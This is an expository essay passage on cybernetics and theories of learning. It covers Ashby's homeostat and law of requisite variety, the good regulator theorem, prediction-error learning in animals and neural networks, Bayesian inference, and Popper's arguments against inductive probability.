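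A homeostat in place of the wrongly connected autopilot would also make the roll worse at first. It would then try new settings until one levelled the plane, unless the plane crashed first.

Di Paolo (2006) describes a later version in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*. His robots could find their way to a light, and their artificial neurons changed their connections when they became too active or too quiet. When he swapped the left and right sensors, the neurons became unstable and began to change their connections, and eventually the robots could approach the light again.

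#### Where the homeostat failed

Ashby acknowledged his machine's weaknesses. It either worked or it didn't, rather than improving gradually like a puppy learning to walk. If it adapted to one environment and then to another, it had to start again when the first came back, whereas a child who learns two times three doesn't forget two times two. It also had to work slowly, with its switches moving only every two or three seconds, because a good setting needed time to bring the magnets back and a faster machine would have discarded it too soon.

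An ultrastable system also needs an error signal that arrives before damage occurs. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who had never been able to feel pain. At one she broke an arm without complaint, and three months later she injured the other elbow in the same way. More than once, her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

Her case helps with an objection from Di Paolo, who asks in what sense a variable is essential if it can go out of bounds without killing the animal. The best answer is that there must be two sets of limits, and the ones that trigger a change must be well inside the ones that kill. Pain marks the inner limit for most people. Ashby chose the right inner limits for his machine himself, but his theory doesn't explain how an animal comes to have the right ones.

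### "Hunt and stick"

Psychologists would call the homeostat's method trial and error. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby called the term "about as misleading as it can be". He objected that "trial" is singular although the attempts are repeated, and that "error" draws attention away from the success at the end. He preferred the term "hunt and stick".

His simplest example is a machine with two states, *a* and *b*. At each step, a machine in *b* has an even chance of moving to *a*, and a machine in *a* stays there. Of the machines that start in *b*, half reach *a* after one step, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, so the average is two steps. The machine seems to search for *a*, but it only moves at random until it gets there. A golfer may look for a lost ball in much the same way, by walking about until he sees it.

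The bather in the shower learns from her error which way to turn the tap. In the homeostat, an error triggers another random setting but doesn't influence which one, so all the adaptation comes from stopping at the right moment. Ashby imagined a rat too brain-damaged to remember anything about a maze. It will live if it stops to eat when it comes across food, but it will starve if it keeps moving, however many dead ends it has left behind.

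### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby used "regulator" for anything that protects an outcome from disturbances, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a brain. He wanted to know how much any regulator could achieve, so he reduced the problem to a game. The world picks a disturbance, which is a row of the table below. The regulator sees the row and picks a response, which is a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

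| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

A regulator can always produce *a* by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If it loses response γ, it can still produce *a* for disturbances 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 will lead to *b* or *c*. With only response α, all three outcomes occur, and the regulator has no control over which.

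The general rule follows from the fact that no column contains the same letter twice. To get the same outcome in two rows, the regulator has to use two different columns. With *c* columns it can therefore get any one outcome in at most *c* rows, so a table with *r* rows leaves at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. In logarithms it becomes a subtraction:

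*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

With 16 possible disturbances (4 bits) and 4 possible responses (2 bits), at least 4 different outcomes (2 bits) will occur. This limit follows from the table itself, so no invention can get round it, but it does depend on the condition about columns. A tortoise's shell turns many different bites into the same harmless bump, so the tortoise needs fewer responses than the law would otherwise require.

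The law also applies to a steady stream of disturbances, and there speed matters, because a faster regulator can make more distinct responses in a day. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. They would have to work about 17 times as fast to report everything. The general would also have to speak 28 times as fast, because he dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

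He might do better to look for a pattern. If he found that all ten divisions always made the same movements, the enemy's variety would drop from ten million bits a day to one million, and the signallers would need less than double their current speed. Ashby thought that when a regulator's capacity is fixed, the only hope is to discover such a constraint. So knowledge about the disturbances can substitute for a lot of speed.

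### Why success cuts off the signal

The regulator in the table detects the disturbance before it responds, but many regulators can't. A laboratory water bath with a thermostat can't detect that someone is about to put a cold flask into it, so its heater comes on only after the water has begun to cool. Ashby called a regulator error-controlled if it gets information about a disturbance only through the disturbance's effect on the outcome.

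He argued that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the water's temperature is its only source of information about disturbances such as flasks, draughts or open doors. If it kept the temperature exactly right, it would get no information about them. The more closely it controls the temperature, the less information it has to act on.

The table allows a stricter version of the argument. Suppose two different disturbances led to the same outcome. An error-controlled regulator responds only to the outcome, so it would make the same response to both. The same letter would then appear twice in one column, but no column has a repeated letter. So the three disturbances must lead to three different outcomes.

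Thermostats work without contradicting this proof, because different outcomes can be close together. Suppose the heater supplies 9 degrees of warmth for every degree the bath is below its target. A draught that would otherwise cool the water by 10 degrees leaves it 1 degree low, because the heater makes up the other 9. A draught that would otherwise cool it by 20 degrees leaves it 2 degrees low. Each draught still has its own effect on the temperature, as the proof requires, but the effects are a tenth as large. As Ashby put it, small errors give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones.

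A regulator with a memory can do better still against a lasting disturbance. Once the water was at exactly the right temperature, the bather left the tap where her earlier errors had led her to turn it, so the correction remained after the error was gone. But she had to feel cold water first, and she will feel it again if someone starts the washing machine.

#### The cow in the cold wind

The alternative to control by error is to respond to the cause of an error before the error occurs. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) illustrate both methods with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, part of its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, which is control by error. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold and the body has already responded.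 They call control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", and say that higher organisms have evolved away from it.

That judgement leaves out the main advantage of control by error, which is that it works against causes nobody has thought of. One thermometer in the water bath detects the effect of cold flasks, open doors, patches of sunlight and anything else that changes the temperature. A bath that responded only to causes would need a separate detector for each. Ashby gives the example of the body's response to thin air. People who live at high altitude grow more red blood cells, and so do people with some kinds of heart disease, because in both cases the tissues are short of oxygen. A body that responded only to altitude would not make the extra cells in heart disease.

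### What a good regulator has to model

Conant and Ashby then proved the theorem in their title. They measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the same thing always happens, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied and more evenly spread. The best regulators are those that make it as small as possible.

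The proof is short.

1. Suppose that in some state of the system a regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
2. Changing how often it makes each response can make the commoner outcome commoner still. That always lowers the entropy. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, for example, while a 60–40 split has 0.97.
3. So the regulator wasn't one of the best. In any given state, all the responses that one of the best regulators makes must lead to the same outcome.
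4. Switching between responses that lead to the same outcome is a needless complication, so the simplest of the best regulators makes just one response in each state.

Such a regulator therefore follows a rule that assigns a response to every state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model. They inferred that the brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

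The theorem proves only that the best regulator needs a definite response for each state, which is much less than its title suggests. A card in a railway signal box that listed which levers to pull for each arrangement of trains would count as a model, although nobody could use it to work out where a train would be in five minutes. If one response were best in every state, the model would be an instruction to always do the same thing. And because low entropy means only that the outcome is constant, a regulator that held a bath at 80 °C when it should be at 37 °C would count as perfect. The theorem leaves open whether a brain chooses its responses by picturing the world and predicting what will happen.

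### Does anticipation replace correction?

Control can work without error correction within a single act. The cow produces heat before its blood cools, and the snake completes its strike without any feedback. These cases refute the claim that error correction is necessary if that means it must take place during every intelligent act.

It is harder to explain how the cow came to respond correctly to a cold wind. Conant and Ashby say that a regulator's model may have been made deliberately or may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". Natural selection would improve a regulator in this second way. The kitten improves within its own lifetime, and it probably anticipates being burned partly because it has got too close before.

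Not all anticipation has such a history. An engineer who knows some physics can calculate how much heat a bath will lose when someone puts a cold flask in it, and build a heater that responds correctly the first time. A defender of error correction could reply that physicists arrived at their theories by correcting errors. That may be so, but this reply is similar to Campbell's about hidden blind trials and just as hard to test.

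A better argument for control by error is that, as Conant and Ashby point out, the best rule for responding to a system changes when the system does. Suppose the cow grows a thick winter coat. The same wind now takes away less heat, so the old response makes the cow too hot. Its blood temperature can reveal this even if the nerves in its skin sense the same wind as before. A regulator that only anticipated would go on making the mistake, like the autopilot with its ailerons reversed. Conant and Ashby describe control by error as the cow's reserve for when anticipation fails. The error could also be used to adjust the anticipation, much as theories of learning by prediction error propose.

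Anticipation can replace correction as long as the world stays as it was when the model behind the predictions was made. Once the world changes, something has to detect that the model is wrong.

### A thousand parts

Ashby knew that random search is hopeless in a large system, and he calculated how long it would take. Suppose a system has a thousand parts, each with a 1/2 probability of reaching a good setting each second. The time the whole system takes depends on what happens to the parts that succeed early.

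- **All at once.** If the system keeps nothing until every part succeeds in the same second, the chance of success each second is (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰. The average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries.
- **One after another.** If each part keeps its good setting and the next one then begins, each takes 2 seconds on average. The whole system takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.
- **Independently.** If all the parts hunt at the same time and each stops when it succeeds, about 500 are left after one second, 250 after two and one after ten. The last one finishes after about 11 seconds on average.

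The 1952 edition, even in its corrected reprint of 1954, gives about 8 minutes if the parts succeed one after another and half a second if they succeed independently. These figures don't fit Ashby's formulas, *N*/*p* and roughly 1/*p* for *N* parts that each have probability *p* of success. He seems to have multiplied by 1/2 when he should have divided, since 1,000 × 1/2 is 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes. Dividing gives 2,000 seconds and 2 seconds. Even 2 seconds is too short, because it is the average for one part, and the system isn't finished until the slowest of the thousand is. These errors don't affect his conclusion, because the gap between minutes and 10²⁹¹ centuries is so large.

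Extra speed doesn't help much if a machine can't keep its partial successes. Suppose all the parts of a system must succeed together, and each has an even chance on every attempt. At one attempt per second, a system of 20 parts takes about 12 days. A machine a million times as fast could manage only 40 parts in about the same time, and would need about 3 × 10²⁸⁵ centuries for a thousand. The slower machine could finish a thousand parts in half an hour if it kept its partial successes.

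Ashby considered whether more speed would solve the problem, in a related calculation about a homeostat that needs one setting to suit several environments. If a setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting each environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find a setting for one, then finding a setting that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. He concluded that no likely increase in speed could make up for such a delay.

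Ashby also gave the example of someone beside a road who wants to see cars with number plates ending in each digit from 0 to 9. If ten cars in a row have to show the digits in order, she will wait for about ten billion cars. If she can look for a 0, then wait for a 1, and so on, she needs about a hundred. (Ashby's figure of about fifty is too low, because each digit takes ten cars on average.) If she can tick off the digits in any order, she needs about 29.

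#### When a system can keep its partial successes

To keep the parts of a solution that work, you have to be able to tell which ones they are. The woman beside the road can see that she has found her 0. Someone opening a combination lock with four dials can't tell that the first dial is right, and may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicked at the correct digit, 40 tries would always be enough. Similarly, Duhem pointed out that a scientist whose prediction fails often can't tell which of her assumptions is wrong, unless she can find a way to test them separately.

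A change in one part must also not disturb the others. In the homeostat every magnet affected every other, so a change that helped one could upset the rest. Ashby quotes an experiment by the zoologist G. H. Parker on a sea anemone, whose parts are much more separate. Parker fed one side of its mouth with bits of meat and bits of filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials the anemone took only the meat. When he moved to the other side, it accepted the paper again until that side had learned too. Changes on one side didn't disturb what the other had learned, but what one side learned didn't help the other either.

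Ashby concluded that a large system faces a conflict between speed and complexity. A system whose parts are all connected can represent a complicated world but takes almost forever to adapt, while one whose parts are all separate adapts quickly but can't coordinate them. He thought brains avoid both extremes by having temporary connections. For example, a learner driver who changes gear may find the car heading for the pavement, because her steering still depends on what her other hand is doing. With practice she can change gear without affecting the steering, and can then get better at either without making the other worse.

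## Whether correction causes learning or follows from inference

A cow that grows a winter coat has to respond differently to a cold wind, but the cyberneticians didn't explain in detail how a brain makes such changes. Many psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers think that learning consists of reducing prediction error, the difference between what was expected and what was observed. Those who see learning as inference often use the same equations, so much of the evidence fits both views. The two views differ on a few questions, such as whether anyone learns anything when a prediction comes true.

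### Learning from surprise

Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at signals that came before food. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for this kind of learning:

Δ*V* = *k*(λ − *V*)

Here *V* is how strongly the animal expects food after the signal, λ is the expectation that the food would justify, and *k* is the gain. If λ is 100 and *k* is one half, *V* rises from 0 to 50, then 75, then 87.5. The gap between *V* and λ halves each time, as the bather's 8-degree gap did.

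When two signals come together, the animal compares the food with the sum of both expectations. This explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin found in rats. He taught them that one signal predicted an outcome, then added a second signal. The rats learned little about the second signal, although the outcome followed it every time. By the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the first signal already had a *V* of 100, so there was no error to learn from.

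The rule also implies that food can weaken an animal's expectation of food. *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (Rescorla, 2003) describes an experiment in which Lattal and Nakajima taught rats that a light and a sound each came before a food pellet. They then presented the light and sound together, followed by one pellet. Under the rule, the rats' combined expectation was twice what one pellet justified, so the error was negative. Afterwards the rats responded much less to the sound alone. Rescorla calls error correction perhaps the key idea in the modern understanding of conditioning, but admits that his own rule is wrong in many ways.

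### An error signal in the brain

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that some neurons behave much like the error in these equations. The neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections in the brain change. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys fired more when a reward came unexpectedly and less when an expected reward failed to come. A fully expected reward did not change their firing. If a reward is late, the neurons fire less at the moment it was due and more when it arrives (*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*).

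The neurons also fired at signals that predicted a reward, before the reward itself. Schultz and his colleagues explained this with temporal-difference learning, a rule from computer science that compares each prediction with the next one:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here δ is the error, *r* is any reward received between the two estimates, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose a backgammon player thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, and two moves later thinks she has 40%. With γ at 1 and no reward in between, the error is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so she can lower her estimate for the earlier position before the game ends. Programs trained with this rule have played backgammon at master level.

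These recordings show that dopamine accompanies prediction errors, but not that it causes learning. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does by repeating the blocking experiment in rats while stimulating their dopamine neurons with light. The stimulation acted as an artificial prediction error, and the rats learned about the second signal, which they otherwise would not have done. This is good evidence that correction causes at least some learning in brains.

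### Gradient descent and backpropagation

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. In gradient descent, a computer works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For a network with a single layer, this is essentially the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which engineers call least mean squares.

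With more layers, it is harder to tell how much each weight contributed to the error. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the output. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. The input is 1, so the output is 6, but it should be 5.

1. The output is too high by 1.
2. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by 2 times as much, because the first weight has doubled the input. So the second weight gets a correction of 1 × 2 = 2.
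3. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by 3 times as much, because the second weight triples whatever reaches it. So the first weight gets a correction of 1 × 3 = 3.
4. With a step size of 0.05, the weights fall from 2 and 3 to 1.85 and 2.9. The output is now 1.85 × 2.9 = 5.365, and more than half the error has gone.

The same method works for billions of weights at once. In the guessing game, this would be like hearing "higher" or "lower" about every digit of a very long number. The method also partly answers Duhem's question of which assumption to blame, but only for small changes to weights the network already has.

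### Predictive processing and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark have extended prediction error from learning to perception and action. In their theory, known as predictive processing, higher areas of the brain continually predict the activity of lower areas, and the lower areas send back the mismatch. The brain can reduce the mismatch by changing the prediction, but a strong prediction can also outweigh the evidence. The hollow side of a mask usually seems to bulge outwards because the viewer has spent a lifetime seeing ordinary faces.

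In predictive processing, the brain can also reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory signals by acting. Someone reaching for a cup predicts that her hand is at the cup, and her muscles move the hand until the prediction is true. The brain gives more weight to reliable signals, so a driver in fog relies less on what she sees.

Friston, Clark and Christopher Thornton replied in 2012 to the obvious objection that a creature seeking only to avoid surprises should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. They argued that what counts as surprising depends on the creature. People have evolved to expect to be fed, warm and in company, so a person who stays in a dark room soon faces large prediction errors. Friston adds that an animal acts to reduce its uncertainty about the future, which gives it a reason to explore.

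The reply explains why people leave the room, but it changes what "prediction" means. A prisoner who knows that no food is coming predicts her hunger perfectly and is still hungry. Her "expectation" of being fed is a goal, like the setting on a thermostat. Learning to predict better won't feed her, so predictive processing needs goals that don't come from accurate prediction.

### The same answer by inference

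People who see learning as inference start from Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. For two hypotheses, A and B, it can be written as

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence | A) / *P*(evidence | B)

Under Bayes' rule, if hypothesis A makes the evidence three times as likely as hypothesis B does, the odds of A against B triple. The rule has no term for error, and the odds can change even if neither hypothesis is wrong about anything.

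Suppose someone expects it to be 10 °C outside, with a variance of 4, so she is typically off by about 2 degrees. Her thermometer reads 16 °C, and its noise has a variance of 2. If both uncertainties are normally distributed, she can reach the best estimate in three ways.

- **By weighing evidence.** Bayes' rule gives an average in which each number counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance: (10 × ¼ + 16 × ½) / (¼ + ½) = 14.
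- **By correcting an error.** The reading is 6 degrees above her prediction. She moves towards it by a fraction 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and 10 + 2/3 × 6 = 14.
- **By minimising error.** Any estimate *x* differs both from what she expected and from what she saw. The sum of the weighted squared errors, (*x* − 10)²/4 + (16 − *x*)²/2, is smallest when *x* is 14.

The arithmetic doesn't settle whether correction causes learning or follows from inference. But inference gives a reason for the size of the gain, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule does not. Rescorla and Wagner left the gain, *k*, for experimenters to fit to the data. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, replaces it with the gain from the Kalman filter, a form of Bayes' rule that engineers use to track moving objects. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* uses a more elaborate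 model in which the gain is again a ratio of precisions, or inverse variances.

The right gain depends on how fast the world changes. If the temperature outside is constant, the gain falls from 2/3 to 2/5, then 2/7, because each reading makes her more certain. If the temperature drifts between readings with a variance of 1, old readings go out of date and the gain settles at one half. From then on, her estimates follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule with *k* = ½.

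Training a neural network can also be described as both error correction and inference. Gershman notes that when noise follows a bell curve, the weights that minimise squared error are also the ones that make the data most probable. Backpropagation can therefore be a way of doing inference, although it usually produces one set of weights, with no measure of how uncertain they are.

### At most ten mistakes

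The halving algorithm is an even simpler case in which correction and inference coincide. Suppose 1,024 forecasters each predict every day whether it will rain, and one of them is always right, but nobody knows which. A listener can do the following:

1. Predict whatever the majority of the remaining forecasters predict.
2. At the end of the day, dismiss everyone who was wrong.

Whenever the listener is wrong, at least half of the remaining forecasters were wrong too, leaving at most 512 after one mistake, 256 after two and 1 after ten. The last forecaster is always right, so the listener makes at most ten mistakes, however many years the forecasts go on.

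A Popperian would call this eliminating false theories. It is also Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 1/1,024 for each forecaster. The listener can learn even when her own prediction is right, because up to half of the forecasters may have been wrong. So the claim that learning requires errors is much easier to defend if the errors of discarded hypotheses count as well as the learner's own.

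In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every hypothesis that a computer can express. In Solomonoff induction, the forecasters are all possible programs, and a program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*n*, so short programs count for more. The total weight is at most 1. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the data. If the learner always makes the prediction with more weight behind it, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, but the total cannot fall below 2^−1000, the weight of the true program. So the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

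No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next prediction or run forever. It serves as an ideal for real learners to approximate.

### A measure of intelligence with no errors in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weighting to turn their definition of intelligence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) *V*(π, μ)

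The agent is π, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ in which total reward is limited. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Nothing in the formula refers to errors or correction. But the agent has to do well in many environments without being told which one it is in, so it has to find out. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward. If a light always marks the right button, an agent that starts by trying lit buttons never makes a mistake. Without a clue, an agent has to press one button and, if nothing happens, press the other. It gets credit only for the reward, not for correcting itself. In this theory, a good agent corrects itself when making a mistake is the most efficient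 way to get information.

### When a prediction comes true

Suppose the thermometer had read 10 °C, as expected. The Rescorla–Wagner rule changes nothing, because the error is zero. A Popperian would say the prediction has survived a test and nothing needs correcting. A Bayesian still expects 10 °C, but her variance has fallen from 4 to 4/3. If the next reading is 16 °C, she will move only two fifths of the way towards it, to 12.4 °C. Without the first reading, she would have moved to 14 °C.

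In this example, her variance falls to 4/3 whatever the thermometer reads, so she could have calculated the fall before she looked. Since the fall doesn't depend on the reading, it can't be a response to a mismatch. A defender of error correction therefore can't explain it by saying that she had been too unsure of herself and has now corrected that.

Animals also seem to learn when there is no prediction error. If an animal hears a tone many times with no consequence, it is slower to learn later that the tone comes before food. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't explain this effect, called latent inhibition, because the animal expected no food and got none, so there was no error to learn from. Gershman's explanation is that the animal grows more certain that the tone is unimportant, which lowers the gain, so later errors change its expectations less. This also explains why the effect weakens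 if time passes before the food begins, since the animal becomes less certain when the world may have changed.

Inference also explains how animals can revise their expectations about a signal that is absent. Suppose a tone and a light together come before 100 units of food. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either will credit each with 50. If the tone alone then brings 100, the light must bring 0. The Rescorla–Wagner rule leaves the estimate for the light at 50, because it updates expectations only for signals that are present. In experiments of this kind, responses to the absent signal do fall. The tone brought more food than expected, which is an error, but working out what that error means for the light takes inference.

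In *Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence*, Bayesian models that track uncertainty also fitted people's behaviour better than the Rescorla–Wagner rule, even after allowing for their extra complexity. The evidence counts against the idea that each change in what an animal knows is a response to a prediction error. It doesn't prove that brains follow Bayes' rule, because latent inhibition can also be explained by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's 1980 proposal that animals pay less attention to signals that have recently been followed by no surprises.

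#### Ten times as many lessons

A recent experiment poses a problem for both views. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone before giving them sugar water. Some mice got this pairing about once a minute, 50 times a day, and others about once every ten minutes, 6 times a day. Both groups needed the same total time to learn. The mice with frequent rewards took 94 pairings on average, and those with rare rewards took about 9. If each pairing had brought the same correction, the mice with frequent rewards would have learned in about a tenth of the time.

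A simple inference doesn't predict this either. The sugar water came 1.25 seconds after the tone began. If rewards came at random, once a minute on average, the chance of one arriving in a given 1.25 seconds would be about 1 in 48. With one every ten minutes, it would be about 1 in 480. So when rewards are rare, each pairing is better evidence that the tone matters. But independent evidence multiplies the odds, and since 480 is about 48^1.6, one rare pairing should be worth only about 1.6 frequent ones, not ten.

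Burke and colleagues conclude that mice learn by looking back after each reward at what came before it, and that they learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Qian and colleagues report results that favour forward prediction, but *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes their interpretation. Whichever account is right, giving the mice many more chances per hour to correct themselves didn't make them learn sooner.

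### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses that the learner already has. Suppose someone is sure that a coin lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. In fact it lands heads 10% of the time. She tosses it ten times and gets one head. The odds in favour of 60% are now

(0.6 × 0.4⁹) / (0.9 × 0.1⁹) ≈ 175,000 to 1

She is almost certain of a false hypothesis, and more tosses will make her more certain. Her probabilities have to add up to 1, so when one hypothesis fails badly, another must become more probable, even if it has failed too.

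A Popperian would test the winning hypothesis on its own. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, ten tosses would give at most one head only about once in 600 attempts, so something is probably wrong. Many Bayesian statisticians make the same kind of check. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) separates learning within a model from comparing the model with reality, which it treats as a second step. That step looks a lot like error correction, because it begins with a mismatch and, if all goes well, ends with a new model.

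A Bayesian could avoid the problem by starting with every possible hypothesis, as Solomonoff did, but no computer could do the calculation. Any real learner has to leave some hypotheses out and add some of them later, which is the difficulty Thomas raises about fixed hypothesis spaces. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) defines intelligence as the ability to develop new knowledge or correct existing knowledge. It makes sense to list these separately, because the coin-tosser can learn from a failed check that she needs another hypothesis without learning that the answer is 10%. Neither Bayes' rule nor Popper's account explains where new hypotheses come from.

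### Popper's case against inductive probability

One of Popper's arguments against making theories probable concerns two theories that both imply everything seen so far. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, gives these examples:

- All swans are white.
- All swans are violet, except in Austria, where they are white.

Under each theory, a swan in Austria is white with probability 1, so seeing a white swan there multiplies the odds between the theories by 1. Even a million such sightings would leave the odds unchanged. Masrani concludes that nobody can discover laws of nature by using probability.

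The mathematics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Observing one swan in Hungary would settle the question, and the Austrian swans do count against theories on which they were unlikely. Until then, the preference for the first theory has to come from the starting odds. Solomonoff's weights would favor the first theory because the one with the exception takes longer to state. If it needs 20 more bits, it starts about a million times less probable. A critic can fairly ask why shorter theories should start out more probable. But Popper's followers need a similar preference, because both theories have survived the same tests. Deutsch, for example, would reject the violet swans as a bad explanation.

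#### Rain on a cloudy morning

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, offered a more ambitious argument, which they described as "pretty". It is easiest to follow with numbers. Here are 100 days in an imaginary town:

| | Rain later | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy morning | 30 | 20 |
| Clear morning | 20 | 30 |

It rains on 50 days out of 100, but on 30 of the 50 cloudy ones. So a cloudy morning raises the probability of rain from 50% to 60%, which looks like inductive support. Popper and Miller split "it will rain" into two statements that are together equivalent to it:

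- **"It will rain or the morning is cloudy."** This is true on 70 days. Once someone sees clouds it is certain, so its probability rises by 30 points.
- **"It will rain or the morning is clear."** This is true on 80 days. Once someone sees clouds, it is true only if it rains, so its probability falls from 80% to 60%, a drop of 20 points.

The two changes add up to 30 − 20 = 10 points, the same as the rise in the probability of rain. The statement that gained follows logically from the clouds, so Popper and Miller say no induction was involved. The other statement, which they consider the part of the forecast that goes beyond the evidence, became less probable. They proved that, except in trivial cases, evidence lowers the probability of this part of any hypothesis.

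Few philosophers dispute the algebra, but most critics reject the claim that "it will rain or the morning is clear" is the part that goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* points out that most of what a hypothesis implies follows from neither part alone. For example, deducing "it will rain" takes both parts. That statement goes beyond the fact that the morning is cloudy, yet that fact makes it more probable. Popper and Miller replied that their critics should find a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence, and some tried. But the burden is on Popper and Miller, because their proof depends on their own definition.

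*On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (Eells, 1988) disputes the claim that the 30-point gain is purely deductive. In a hypothetical second town, it rains on 40 of the 50 clear days instead of 20. Clouds there lower the probability of rain from 70% to 60%. "It will rain or the morning is clear" falls by 20 points, as before, but "it will rain or the morning is cloudy" rises by only 10. The logical relations between the statements are the same in both towns, so they can't explain why one gain is 30 points and the other 10. The difference comes from how often rain and clouds occur together, which is what people learn by induction.

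#### Bold theories

Popper had another reason to distrust probability, which these replies do not refute. Scientists want informative theories, but the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is. "It will rain at 3:10 for twelve minutes" is more informative than "it will rain" but less likely to be true. Someone who wanted only probable beliefs would therefore do best to believe very little.

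Bayesians can agree with this and still explain why bold theories are worth testing. Deutsch's lamp, for example, flashed red a hundred times in a row. If the theory that allowed any colour gave red a probability of one third each time, the flashes shift the odds towards the theory that required red by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. So a Bayesian would reject the same theory that Deutsch does, because it made the red flashes improbable.

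The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that scientists routinely reason from evidence to theories. He cites the reports in which biologists and climate scientists defended their conclusions against sceptics, and finds sustained inductive arguments in them. But he also denies that any single formal rule covers all such reasoning. If he is right, Popper was wrong to leave induction out of science, and Bayesians are wrong to think that one rule describes all inductive reasoning.

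## Whether anything can be learned without making mistakes

Psychologists have found several cases in which animals and children seem to learn something without first making a mistake. Whether these cases refute the claim that learning requires error correction depends on what counts as an error, because a learner who does nothing wrong can still expect the wrong thing.

### Pigeons that hardly ever pecked green

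In 1963 the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught pigeons to peck a disc when it was red and leave it alone when it was green. Pecking brought food only when the disc was red. Pigeons trained in the usual way may peck at green hundreds of times before they stop. Terrace introduced the green light before his birds had had much practice with red, and at first he made it so dim and brief that they had little reason or time to peck at it. He then made it brighter and longer until it differed from the red light only in colour. These birds pecked at green only a handful of times.

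The birds made mistakes if Terrace started late or used a full-strength green light from the beginning. Unlike birds that had learned without mistakes, those that had made them became agitated when the green light appeared and sometimes pecked at it in bursts.

Terrace may have worked out his training schedule by trial and error, as a defender of error correction could point out. A trainer who brightens the green light too quickly will see the pigeons peck at it and slow down next time. But the pigeons would have learned just as well if Terrace had found the schedule by luck.

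Looking for errors in what the pigeons expected is more promising. Once red has brought food, a bird probably half expects food when the disc lights up green. When none comes, its expectation should fall under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, even if the bird never moves. If so, the bird should learn that green means no food, whereas Terrace thought green stayed neutral for birds that had made no mistakes. Later experiments tested such birds with a range of colours, and most of the birds pecked least at the colour that had never brought food. This supports the idea that they had made hidden errors of expectation, although a bird that only kept count of when food came would behave the same way.

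### Rats that learned a maze before it held food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) put hungry rats in a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. By day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well as the first. Ormrod (2008) notes that the third group even overtook the first.

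These rats had gone into many blind alleys, but a blind alley is a mistake only for an animal trying to get somewhere else, and without food the rats had no obvious goal. They did improve slightly before day 11, perhaps because reaching the end got them out of the maze.

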